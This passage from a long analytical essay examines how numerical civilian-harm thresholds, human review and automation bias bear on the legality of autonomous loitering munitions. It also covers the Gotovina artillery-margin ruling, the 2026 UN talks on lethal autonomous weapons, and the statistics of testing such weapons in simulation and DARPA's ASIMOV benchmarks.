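Gersten, however, says that he and his superiors went back to the law of armed conflict whenever a strike exceeded the limit. Planners in 2003 also changed or dropped many strikes. In these examples, people exercised judgment on strikes above the limit or when they had plenty of time. Dorsey's concern is strongest for strikes below the limit that commanders have to approve quickly, and none of the accounts shows how carefully they considered those.

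The dispute is easier to resolve for an autonomous munition. The NCV left the proportionality judgment to a person even when the casualty estimate was below the limit. If an engineer makes the number the munition's only test of proportionality, nobody makes that judgment at the time of the strike, and the munition may attack whenever the estimate is below the limit. The number would then have to be conservative, which an NCV was never designed to be. An armed force therefore can't justify a munition's limit by pointing out that its commanders have used the same figure for years.

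### Numbers as such and numbers set high

Some of these problems would arise with any limit, while others depend on how high the limit is. An NCV of zero and one of thirty both fail if the estimate misses a hundred people in a building, or if staff are too rushed to make a proper estimate. Neither accounts for the chance that the target has already left.

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) determines how much expected civilian harm a strike can involve before it needs approval from a higher command. With an NCV of zero, any strike expected to injure even one civilian needs that approval, so even a careless officer can't read the limit as permission to kill civilians. If the limit is twenty, a strike expected to harm nineteen civilians needs no further approval. An NCV of zero would also anchor judgments towards caution, so anchoring is not in itself an argument against numerical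 limits.

Very low limits have a different drawback from the one Deptula describes. If nearly every strike near civilians needs higher approval, the senior officer may have little time for each of the requests and may start approving them automatically, as Austin's unbroken record might suggest.

Woods told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower NCVs lead to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but simply comparing death tolls couldn't prove it, because commanders are likely to raise the limit when fighting intensifies, and intense fighting kills more civilians anyway. In Gaza, the number of strikes and the range of targets grew as the limit rose, so no one can tell from the death toll alone how much harm the higher limit caused.

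It is even harder to test whether numerical limits themselves do harm, because that would require comparing commanders who have a limit with similar commanders who have none, in similar battles. The Pentagon's 2018 decision might have allowed such a comparison, but there are no reliable figures for predicted and actual deaths before and after the change. The record therefore supports a strong warning against high limits and a weaker one against limits in general.

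### The 200-metre margin in the Gotovina case

In the ICTY case against Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, the disputed number was a margin of error for artillery. No judge proposed it as a limit on civilian deaths. In August 1995, Croatian forces retook the Krajina, a region that Croatian Serbs had controlled since 1991. Prosecutors accused Gotovina of, among other crimes, unlawfully shelling Knin and three smaller towns. The central question was whether the shelling was indiscriminate, rather than whether it was disproportionate.

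The trial judges had evidence of where many shells had landed and where the military targets were, but they had to infer what the gunners had aimed at. They decided that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target could have been aimed at it, and they treated shells that landed further away as evidence that the gunners had fired at civilian areas. From this and other evidence, such as Gotovina's order to put the towns under artillery fire, they inferred that the attacks on all four towns were unlawful. That inference was central to their finding that Croatian leaders had planned to drive Serb civilians out of the region. In 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

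In 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre margin. The trial judges didn't explain where the number came from, and no evidence in the case supported it. Witnesses had described how wind, air temperature and the speed of a shell leaving the barrel affect accuracy, but the trial judges made no findings about these effects. They also applied one margin to all four towns, although accuracy depends on how far a gun is from its target.

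Suppose, for example, that a gun's typical error is 1 per cent of its range. At 10 kilometres the error is 100 metres, so a shell that lands 190 metres from the target is suspicious, but it is excused because it falls within the 200-metre margin. At 25 kilometres the error is 250 metres, so an ordinary miss falls outside the same margin and counts as evidence of a crime.

Three of the five appeal judges held that, without the margin, the remaining evidence couldn't support the finding of unlawful shelling, and they acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant Mladen Markač. The other two dissented strongly, arguing that the remaining evidence still pointed to unlawful attacks.

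One small part of the case did concern proportionality. Croatian gunners had fired twelve shells at an apartment building in Knin where Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb leader, was thought to be. The trial judges accepted that he was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians excessive. They used no number in reaching this finding, but the appeal majority still found their explanation inadequate and criticised them for not making a concrete assessment of the military advantage.

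The appeal judges objected that this margin had no stated basis, but they did not rule out numerical margins altogether. An artillery margin can have a basis, because testers can fire the same gun at the same range many times and measure where the shells land. No such test can show whether one expected death per launcher is the right limit, though a developer who sets that limit can record who chose it, what advantage they assumed and which officers they consulted, and a court could examine those reasons.

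## Human review of thresholds and attacks

Defenders of a conservative threshold also expect people to review it, but "human review" can mean three things. In a threshold review, officials examine the threshold before the armed force deploys the weapon. In an activation review, the commander checks that the threshold suits the current situation before launching the weapon. In an attack review, an officer examines a particular attack before the weapon carries it out.

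### What each review can catch

In the invented engagement, the threshold reviewers can spend weeks examining the proposed limit of one expected death per launcher, its conditions, and records of how well the onboard model predicts harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, so many armed forces have lawyers and engineers who do this kind of work.

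If the reviewers ask for a sample of the attacks that the limit would permit, they will find some like the dive beside the apartment block, where the average of 0.9 deaths includes a one-in-twenty chance of twelve. They can then add a cap on large losses. They can also find that the model underestimates how many people are at home in the evening, an error that can be seen only by comparing many sites. But they can't know where the munition will find a launcher or what the launcher will be worth that day.

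The commander who activates the munition knows far more about the current state of the war, though she may have only half an hour to decide. If her intelligence staff now believe that 60 per cent of the apparent launchers in the sector are decoys, she can lower the limit. She can also add up the expected harm from all the munitions she is about to launch. Her staff may have the map that shows the power cable to the hospital, but she still doesn't know which building a launcher will be parked beside.

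Her review also goes out of date. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2 per cent chance of an event, such as a ceasefire or a mutiny, that would have made her refuse. The chance that such an event has happened is about 0.3 per cent ten minutes after the review and about 11 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶) after six hours.

The officer who reviews a single attack sees the apartment block itself, and has perhaps a minute before the launcher fires or drives away. She may notice that the launcher's crew is shooting at its own army, or that children have just come out of the building. She can't tell from one case that the model's estimates are usually too low.

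| Review | Time in the invented case | What it can catch | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Weeks | A limit that is too high, a missing cap, a biased model | Anything particular to the day or the street |
| Activation | Half an hour | An outdated limit, decoys, too many munitions, a known hazard such as the cable | The building the launcher stops beside, and later events |
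| Attack | A minute | A mutinous crew, a misidentified target, people who have just arrived | Errors that show up only across many attacks |

An armed force can set up the attack review as an approval or as a veto. With an approval, the munition attacks only if the officer consents, so it doesn't attack if the enemy jams the link. With a veto, it attacks unless the officer stops it, so if the link is jammed, the attack goes ahead without review. A munition that always waits for approval no longer attacks autonomously, so the force loses the advantage it wanted from autonomy.

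A compromise is to refer only the attacks whose estimated harm exceeds the threshold, much as the American NCV sent some strikes to a higher command. But in the earlier example of a hundred sites where every attack would in fact exceed the limit, the munition would refer the fifty overestimates to the officer and attack the other fifty sites, so she would never see the cases where the model had underestimated the harm.

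### How review becomes a formality

One Israeli intelligence officer who spoke to +972 about the Lavender system said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The magazine's sources said the check often meant only confirming that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, a person approved each of those targets with very little review.

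Other forces face the same pressure. The Indian news agency IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that the US military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One team working through them one at a time would have had less than a minute and a half for each, or about 14 minutes if ten teams had split the list.

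An older case shows that a trained crew can fail even when its job is to approve a single shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

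Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it with a simulated drone task in "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one image was marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

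The participants were not officers, and they didn't know that the advice was random. Someone who barely remembers an image may reasonably defer to an adviser who sounds sure. But an officer who gets one blurred picture and a label presented with confidence is in much the same position, and deferring would be just as natural for her.

Reviewers' knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they rely on its advice. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared different people rather than following the same people through training, so it can't show that a short course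 makes reviewers worse, but its results are a reason to test reviewers after one.

People sometimes rely on an automated aid even when they have better evidence. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight using accurate gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. In a later experiment by the same group, crews of two did no better than individuals, which suggests that requiring a second signature may not solve the problem.

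Reviewers may also anchor on a number they have just seen, as Dorsey fears officers do with an NCV. In "Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences" (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. The participants first rolled dice the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was about five months after a 3 and about eight months after a 9.

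An officer who sees an estimate of 0.9 beside a limit of 1 may likewise ask how close the two numbers are, when she should ask whether the harm is excessive. There is less evidence for this in targeting than for automation bias. Statman and colleagues found that mentioning a figure of 30 civilian deaths had no clear effect on the officers they studied.

Automation bias matters because a second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose the munition wrongly clears 10 per cent of all unlawful attacks, and an officer working from her own evidence would wrongly clear 20 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 2 per cent get past both. If she relies on the munition's estimate, she will miss the same attacks it does, and close to 10 per cent will get through.

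### Software that informs and software that recommends

Decision-support systems also give commanders information they would otherwise lack. In the invented engagement, such a system could find the power cable on a map of the grid within seconds and warn that cutting it would endanger the hospital. It could also compare the approaches to the launcher and show that a dive from the west would cause 0.6 expected deaths instead of 0.9. Nobody could make that comparison by hand in a minute. People also make mistakes by ignoring machines, as when the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner that their computers had correctly shown to be climbing.

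Woodcock distinguishes systems that supply information from systems that recommend a decision, which helps separate these benefits from the dangers. She considers recommendation systems unfit for judging proportionality. Machine learning finds correlations in past data and produces outputs that fit them. To judge proportionality, people must interpret an open standard for the case in front of them and defend the result with reasons that others can accept or reject. A commander who adopts a system's label of "proportionate" has not done this, even if she would have reached the same answer herself.

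This objection is strongest when the commander sees only the label. She could more safely reach her own view first and then use the recommendation as a second opinion. It would still reflect the judgments of whoever labelled the training cases, and experts disagree widely about how to judge those cases.

Woodcock sees risks in information systems too, because they can be unreliable, biased or opaque, and can shape a decision before anyone knowingly makes it. Suppose a program labels half of the people at risk in the apartment block as probable fighters and leaves them out of the harm figure. The officer then sees an estimate of 0.45 expected deaths. She may weigh that number carefully and still get the answer wrong, because it already depends on the program's doubtful labels.

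Woodcock also stresses that commanders don't judge alone. Analysts and legal advisers contribute, which normally protects against mistakes. But if the analyst accepts the program's labels, the lawyer trusts the analyst and the commander trusts them both, all three may approve an attack based on one output that nobody checked.

Dorsey fears that AI will produce more figures and leave less time to question them, a concern that applies whether or not the figures are accurate. If twenty munitions each refer one attack to the same officer every ten minutes, she has 30 seconds to review each attack. If a proper review takes four minutes, she can keep up with only two munitions, and twenty would need eight officers.

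### Conditions for a review that counts

An attack review is only a formality unless the reviewer has enough time, the evidence behind the estimate, real power to refuse, and a duty to record her reasons.

An armed force can protect the time a reviewer has to decide by launching fewer munitions and by making each munition hold fire when time runs out. If the munition holds fire, the launcher's rockets would kill an average of 1.2 people in the town. Those expected deaths are a reason to employ enough reviewers, but they don't justify treating an officer's silence as consent, because a jammed link or an overloaded screen can also cause silence.

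The evidence should include the image and its age, the spread of possible deaths and the alternatives the munition evaluated. The procedure also has to make her use this evidence, since the students in the flight experiment followed the aid even when accurate gauges contradicted it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in "To Trust or to Think" (2021), found that designs that forced users to think, for instance by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did, although users liked the most effective designs least.

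People who decide before hearing a machine's recommendation may still defer to it. Participants in Holbrook's drone task decided before they heard from the robot, and most changed their minds when it disagreed. However, they could not look at the image again. An officer who has written down her own estimate and can look again has a better basis for keeping that estimate.

An officer's power to refuse an attack depends on how her superiors treat refusals. If she must explain every attack she stops but none that she approves, she has an incentive to approve. Requiring the same short record for both decisions would remove that incentive. An officer who launches an attack might record the advantage she expected, the largest loss she thought plausible, and why waiting was not feasible.

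Having to record their reasons can also make reviewers more careful. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Other kinds of accountability didn't have this effect, so an officer held accountable mainly for her speed may be no more careful than one who isn't held accountable at all.

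Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose the munition proposes 200 attacks, of which four are clearly unlawful. An officer who approves everything is right 196 times, or 98 per cent. A careful officer who catches three of the four but wrongly refuses six lawful attacks scores lower, at 193 times, or 96.5 per cent. A better check is to slip obviously unlawful attacks into exercises and count how many the reviewer stops. This works only for clear cases, such as the refugee camp, because disputed cases have no agreed answer.

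### Whether the law requires a person to judge each attack

Lawyers disagree about whether an activation review can ever replace an attack review. Article 57 of the Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that people make these decisions. It doesn't specify how close to the strike they must decide, or how many strikes one decision can cover.

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the strictest view in "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare" (2016). They compare an attacking force to a public authority with power over individuals. Administrative law often forbids an authority to commit itself in advance so rigidly that it can no longer consider a particular case. A licensing office may have a general policy, for example, but must still listen to an applicant whom the policy doesn't fit. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state makes this kind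 of rigid commitment when it programs an autonomous weapon, because nobody considers the people at risk when the weapon attacks. On this view, even a very conservative limit cannot replace a person's decision at the time.

A gunner can't reconsider after firing a shell either, which is a difficulty for the argument. The best answer is that a shell lands within a minute or so of a decision about a particular target, whereas a munition may search for six hours and find a target that nobody had in mind.

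Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to weapons that comply with the law better than people do. The law of armed conflict, they note, permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't oblige anyone to carry them out. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks whenever its conditions are met would make no such exception. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to refrain as fundamental to human dignity and to keeping war humane, and they fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows.

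A conservative threshold partly answers this objection because it blocks many lawful attacks, but it does so only when the estimate is too high. An officer might spare the launcher beside the apartment block because its crew seems about to surrender, or because she can't bring herself to risk twelve lives that evening. The munition would call off the attack for either reason only if someone had programmed it to.

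If machines did commit fewer violations, insisting on human decisions would save some people through mercy but kill others through error. Nobody has measured either number. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what kind of warfare is acceptable, and it doesn't show that human control would reduce deaths.

They claim that the general principles of humanitarian law give some support for requiring human control, and that human rights law gives more. Humanitarian law usually takes precedence in battle because it is more specific. They suggest that human rights law might take precedence on concerns that the drafters of humanitarian law didn't anticipate, such as this one. This is a proposal for developing the law, and states that don't want to be constrained have no reason to accept it.

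Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, rejects the requirement altogether in "The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict" (2020). He finds no consensus among states that a human must select and engage each target, and thinks the existing duty to review new weapons provides no legal basis for banning those that use machine learning. Schmitt and Thurnher take a similar position in practice, since they think people can make the proportionality decision through how they program and launch the weapon. Draft articles proposed in 2023 by Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States also fit an activation review. Under them, a force would consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon is in use, and how well the weapon performs.

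The treaty's wording favours the view that there is no separate duty to review each attack. But an activation review is not always enough, because the commander must still be able to judge the attacks that her decision covers. She can do this for a ten-minute search of open ground where she knows the two farmhouses. For a six-hour search over a city, she can't know which families will be beside the launcher, so unless the threshold is safe for every site there, she needs an attack review to comply with the existing rule.

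### What states have agreed

In 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a group of governmental experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), contained elements of all three reviews. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with international law, and named proportionality among the requirements.

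The draft called for legal reviews, realistic simulations and steps to reduce automation bias before a weapon is deployed, and for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks when it is activated. It was vaguer about the attack itself, asking for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and attacking targets, without saying whether this must happen before each strike. It also asked states to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could disable itself. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the language on automation bias and urged states to discuss when the risk of such bias would arise.

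The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states in August to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control. The ICRC also repeated its proposals to ban weapons that target people and restrict the rest to striking objects that are military by nature. A rocket launcher would be a permitted target, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers would not, because it might have returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

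The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after closed talks on the most disputed passages. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It also reports that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

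The deleted clause most relevant to attack review would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. IANS, again citing the Washington Post, attributes its removal to the American and Russian delegations. *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, Fakti.bg's Bulgarian account of the same report, describes the clause as covering only certain targets. In either version, the deletion removed the explicit check on individual targets but left the general reference to human judgment.

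States already interpret the remaining wording differently. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A week later, Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

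The adopted report also describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording depends on what a system can do. A munition that can attack by itself therefore fits the description even if its users always have an officer approve the attack.

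American policy leaves similar room for interpretation. Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. In 2018, the United States told the expert group that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS.

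The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions need consensus, so any one opponent could block a treaty mandate. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

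On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Anews reports that the experts will work for two more years and recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In the meantime, a government that buys the loitering munition has to decide from existing law and its own policy whether an officer must approve the dive beside the apartment block.

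## Writing the test and reporting its result

Whatever the government decides about human approval, it has to turn the decision into instructions for the munition. Testers can check whether the munition follows those instructions without settling what "excessive" means, as long as their report is clear about what they tested.

### The conditions

The instructions for the launcher can use the limits from the earlier discussion of conservative thresholds. The munition may attack only if all four of these conditions hold when it commits to the dive:

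- *V*: the permission is valid. Every term the commander attached to the limit still holds (target type, sector, continuing rocket fire, no ceasefire, confirmation within six hours), and headquarters has not withdrawn it.
- *H* ≤ 1: the attack would cause at most one expected death.
- *L* ≤ 0.01: the chance of ten or more deaths is at most 1 per cent.
- *B*: no other available approach offers both fewer expected deaths and a better chance of destroying the launcher.

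In logical form, with "→" for "only if" and "∧" for "and":

attack → *V* ∧ (*H* ≤ 1) ∧ (*L* ≤ 0.01) ∧ *B*

The instructions must also cover what the munition does when an attack fails the test. If *V* is false, it does not attack. If only *B* is false, it switches to the better approach and repeats the test. If *V* is true but *H* or *L* is over its limit, it refers the attack to an officer, and it does not attack if she doesn't answer in time.

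The munition must therefore refer the dive beside the apartment block, because that dive exceeds the cap on *L*, but it may attack the launcher beside the pump house.

A munition that never attacks would satisfy the formula in every run, so testers also need cases where it should attack, such as a working launcher alone in a desert.

A search program needs a score as well as a verdict. Engineers commonly measure how far each quantity is from its limit and take the lowest result. Deaths and probabilities have different units, so the tester can divide each distance by its limit. The apartment block scores (1 − 0.9) ÷ 1 = 0.1 for expected deaths and (0.01 − 0.05) ÷ 0.01 = −4 for the probability of large losses, so its overall score is −4. Another way of scaling would change the size of the score but not its sign, so the verdict would stay the same. Unlike the exchange rate *k*, the scaling affects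 only which cases the search tries next.

Testers also need their own estimate of *H* and *L* to compare with the munition's. They can freeze the simulation at the moment of decision and run it forward thousands of times, varying the wind, the aiming error and the number of people at home. The simulator contains the exact number of residents, but the testers shouldn't use it if no well-informed attacker could have known it. If the munition estimates 0.9 expected deaths and the testers estimate 1.2, the munition has followed its instructions using a bad estimate. The report should list such errors separately from attacks in which the munition acted against its own estimate, because they need different repairs.

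### What a violation or a pass proves

A violation proves that the munition broke its instructions. That is a serious fault even if nobody would have been hurt, since a commander can't rely on a weapon that exceeds its limits. But the violation doesn't prove that the attack was unlawful. A reasonable commander might have accepted 1.05 expected deaths if the launcher was about to fire on a crowded barracks. Harm also doesn't become excessive just because the commander last confirmed the limit six hours and five minutes ago.

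A pass proves that the munition followed its instructions in that run. The pass is evidence of lawful conduct only if the limits are conservative and the conditions guarantee the military advantage the commander assumed. A launcher waiting to be scrapped could meet all four conditions even though destroying it would not justify a single death. The munition could also pass while breaching the duty to take precautions, because *B* compares different approaches but does not include the option of waiting ten minutes.

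| | The attack would be lawful | The attack would be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | The munition and its limits both worked | The limits or conditions were too loose |
| Conditions broken | The munition is faulty, though the attack was defensible | The munition is faulty, and the attack was unlawful |

The program can tell which row a run belongs in, but only a legal judgment can tell which column.

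*V* also has a gap, because a log can show that a permission was in force but not that the officer who issued it had the authority to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents in general. It argues that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it.

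### A campaign of 10,000 runs

Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated missions and find no violations. In 9,400 runs, the munition either estimates zero civilian harm or does not attack. In 520, it attacks with some estimated harm, but within its limits. It refers the other 80 to an officer.

Five experienced officers then review the 80 referred attacks and say whether a reasonable commander could have judged each one proportionate. All five agree that 50 attacks are acceptable and 10 are excessive, and they split on the other 20.

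| Runs | Outcome | What the report can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9,400 | No expected harm, or refusal | There was no harm to weigh, provided the estimates of zero were right |
| 520 | Attack within the limits | The munition followed its instructions |
| 50 | Referred, acceptable to all five | The limits held back attacks that these officers would allow |
| 10 | Referred, excessive to all five | The limits held back attacks that these officers would forbid |
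| 20 | Referred, officers split | Disputed |

The 10 excessive attacks don't count against the munition, because it correctly referred them. The report should also split the 9,400 into harmless attacks and refusals, because refusing thousands of easy targets is a problem that readers couldn't see from the combined figure.

The report should follow the three-verdict scheme and list the 20 attacks as disputed, with the votes and the reasons. If the testers settled them by majority vote instead, replacing one officer could reverse any three-to-two verdict. A majority also wouldn't settle the legal question, since it is enough for one reasonable commander to accept the attack.

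The headline figure also depends on how the testers treat those 20 attacks. The share of referred attacks that are acceptable is 87.5 per cent if the disputed ones count as acceptable, 62.5 per cent if they count as excessive, and 83 per cent if the testers leave them out. A manufacturer and a critic could each choose the figure that suits them from the same votes.

Unanimity among five people is also weaker evidence of general agreement than it seems. If 80 per cent of all officers would accept an attack, five officers chosen at random would all accept it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A larger panel might therefore disagree about some of the 50 attacks.

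### Why the 520 attacks need review

In the 520 attacks within the limits, the munition would have killed people without any officer reviewing the particular case. Underestimates of harm also concentrate in this group, as in the earlier example of a hundred sites. Officers who reviewed only the 80 referrals would miss these underestimates and any limit that was too permissive.

The testers could give the same five officers a random sample of 100 attacks. At four minutes an attack, each officer would need less than seven hours, compared with about 35 hours for all 520. Reviewing all of them is practical once, but probably not after every software update.

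A sample with no excessive attacks would be reassuring but not conclusive. If 14 of the 520 attacks were excessive, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. The testers can add attacks that came close to a limit, but they should report these separately because they are not representative of the 520.

The officers should see the sampled and referred attacks in mixed order, without being told which are which. Otherwise they might approve an attack because the munition had already cleared it, as the research on automation bias would predict.

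### What zero violations shows

If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

That figure covers all the runs, including those where the munition was nowhere near a civilian. There were no violations in the 520 attacks that put civilians at risk, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.6 per cent for those attacks, which is about 19 times higher. A commander who plans to use the munition near a town should look at this higher limit.

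Both figures hold only if the testers drew the runs at random from the conditions they expect in use. A directed search tries unusual combinations far more often than they would occur in use. Forty violations in 10,000 directed runs therefore wouldn't show that the failure rate is 0.4 per cent, and zero violations wouldn't show that it is below 0.03 per cent.

A search is still the better way to find rare faults. Suppose the munition misreads an expired permission only when its clock resets during a dive, which happens in one mission in 100,000. Ten thousand random runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case, while a search that varied the clock might find it within a few hundred runs. A sensible plan is to search for faults, have the engineers repair them, and then estimate the failure rate from a fresh set of random runs.

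"Expected conditions" is an assumption about the war. If the enemy learns the limits and parks ten times as many launchers beside occupied buildings, a fault that occurs only there will become ten times as common. The 0.03 per cent also doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as the mutinous crew.

### Legal reviews of weapons

The test report would be useful evidence for the legal review of new weapons under article 36 of Additional Protocol I. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, that review covers a weapon's normal, anticipated use, so reviewers don't have to foresee every possible misuse. The United States requires legal reviews under its own policy.

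Reviewers can approve the munition for the kind of sector the testers simulated and forbid its use over a city, without declaring every future attack proportionate. To do so, they need the distribution of test scenarios as well as the number of violations. If hardly any of the 10,000 runs took place among tall buildings, the low violation rate is little evidence of how the munition would perform over a city.

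Software updates make a single review less reliable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) notes that systems which change with updates, further training or context challenge the idea of assessing a weapon before deployment. Suppose an update lowers all the munition's harm estimates by 10 per cent. The estimate for a site with 1.1 expected deaths falls to 0.99, so the munition may now attack it although nobody has changed the limit. The armed force should at least repeat the random runs and the officers' review after such an update. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn whether the force repeated these checks.

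### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is funding tests that go beyond checking fixed limits. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited researchers to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. It outlined a 24-month programme and suggested "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to grade a technology's maturity. The New Republic reported a budget request of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025.

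When DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible" (DARPA, 2024).

The call for proposals set three measures of a good benchmark. Coverage is the share of scenarios and systems that the benchmark can evaluate. Repeatability concerns how much small changes in a scenario affect the score. Compactness is how few dimensions the benchmark needs to keep 90 per cent of its coverage. A benchmark could do well on all three and still give the wrong verdict on a disputed attack, because none of them measures whether the verdict is correct.

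DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test result. It acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but its team largely matches the one in Kitware (2024), the software company's announcement of its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract.

Diller and colleagues divided the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI into 135 observable behaviours. For each behaviour, they rate the difficulty of the scenario from 0 to 100, and a system that succeeds earns a score close to that difficulty. They also report a "confidence" figure, the share of behaviours the system got right.

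They tried this on a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. The 215 configurations varied the drone's approach, the target's concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy scenarios, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

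That finding is useful, and it didn't require a theory of proportionality, because a program can detect from a trace that a target was marked near a bystander. It doesn't show that an attack on the target would have been excessive, which would depend on the expected harm and the target's value.

A score quoted without its confidence can make a worse run look better. In the researchers' example, a system succeeds at tasks of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 and scores 30, the lowest of the three. In another run it fails the easiest task, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls from 100 to about 67 per cent.

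Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, studied how to combine several ethical measures into one score. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, compared two invented scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first averaged 15 points for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. A higher total means the scenario is more suitable for using the weapon.

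| Basis for the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The second method reverses the ranking, although the scenarios haven't changed. Akay and colleagues assume that an acceptable way to measure proportionality is already available, and leave finding one to future work.

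They also propose giving less weight to a measure that varies little, such as casualties that are high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking options, since such a measure does little to distinguish them, but it would be dangerous in a test of lawfulness, because every option may cause excessive harm.

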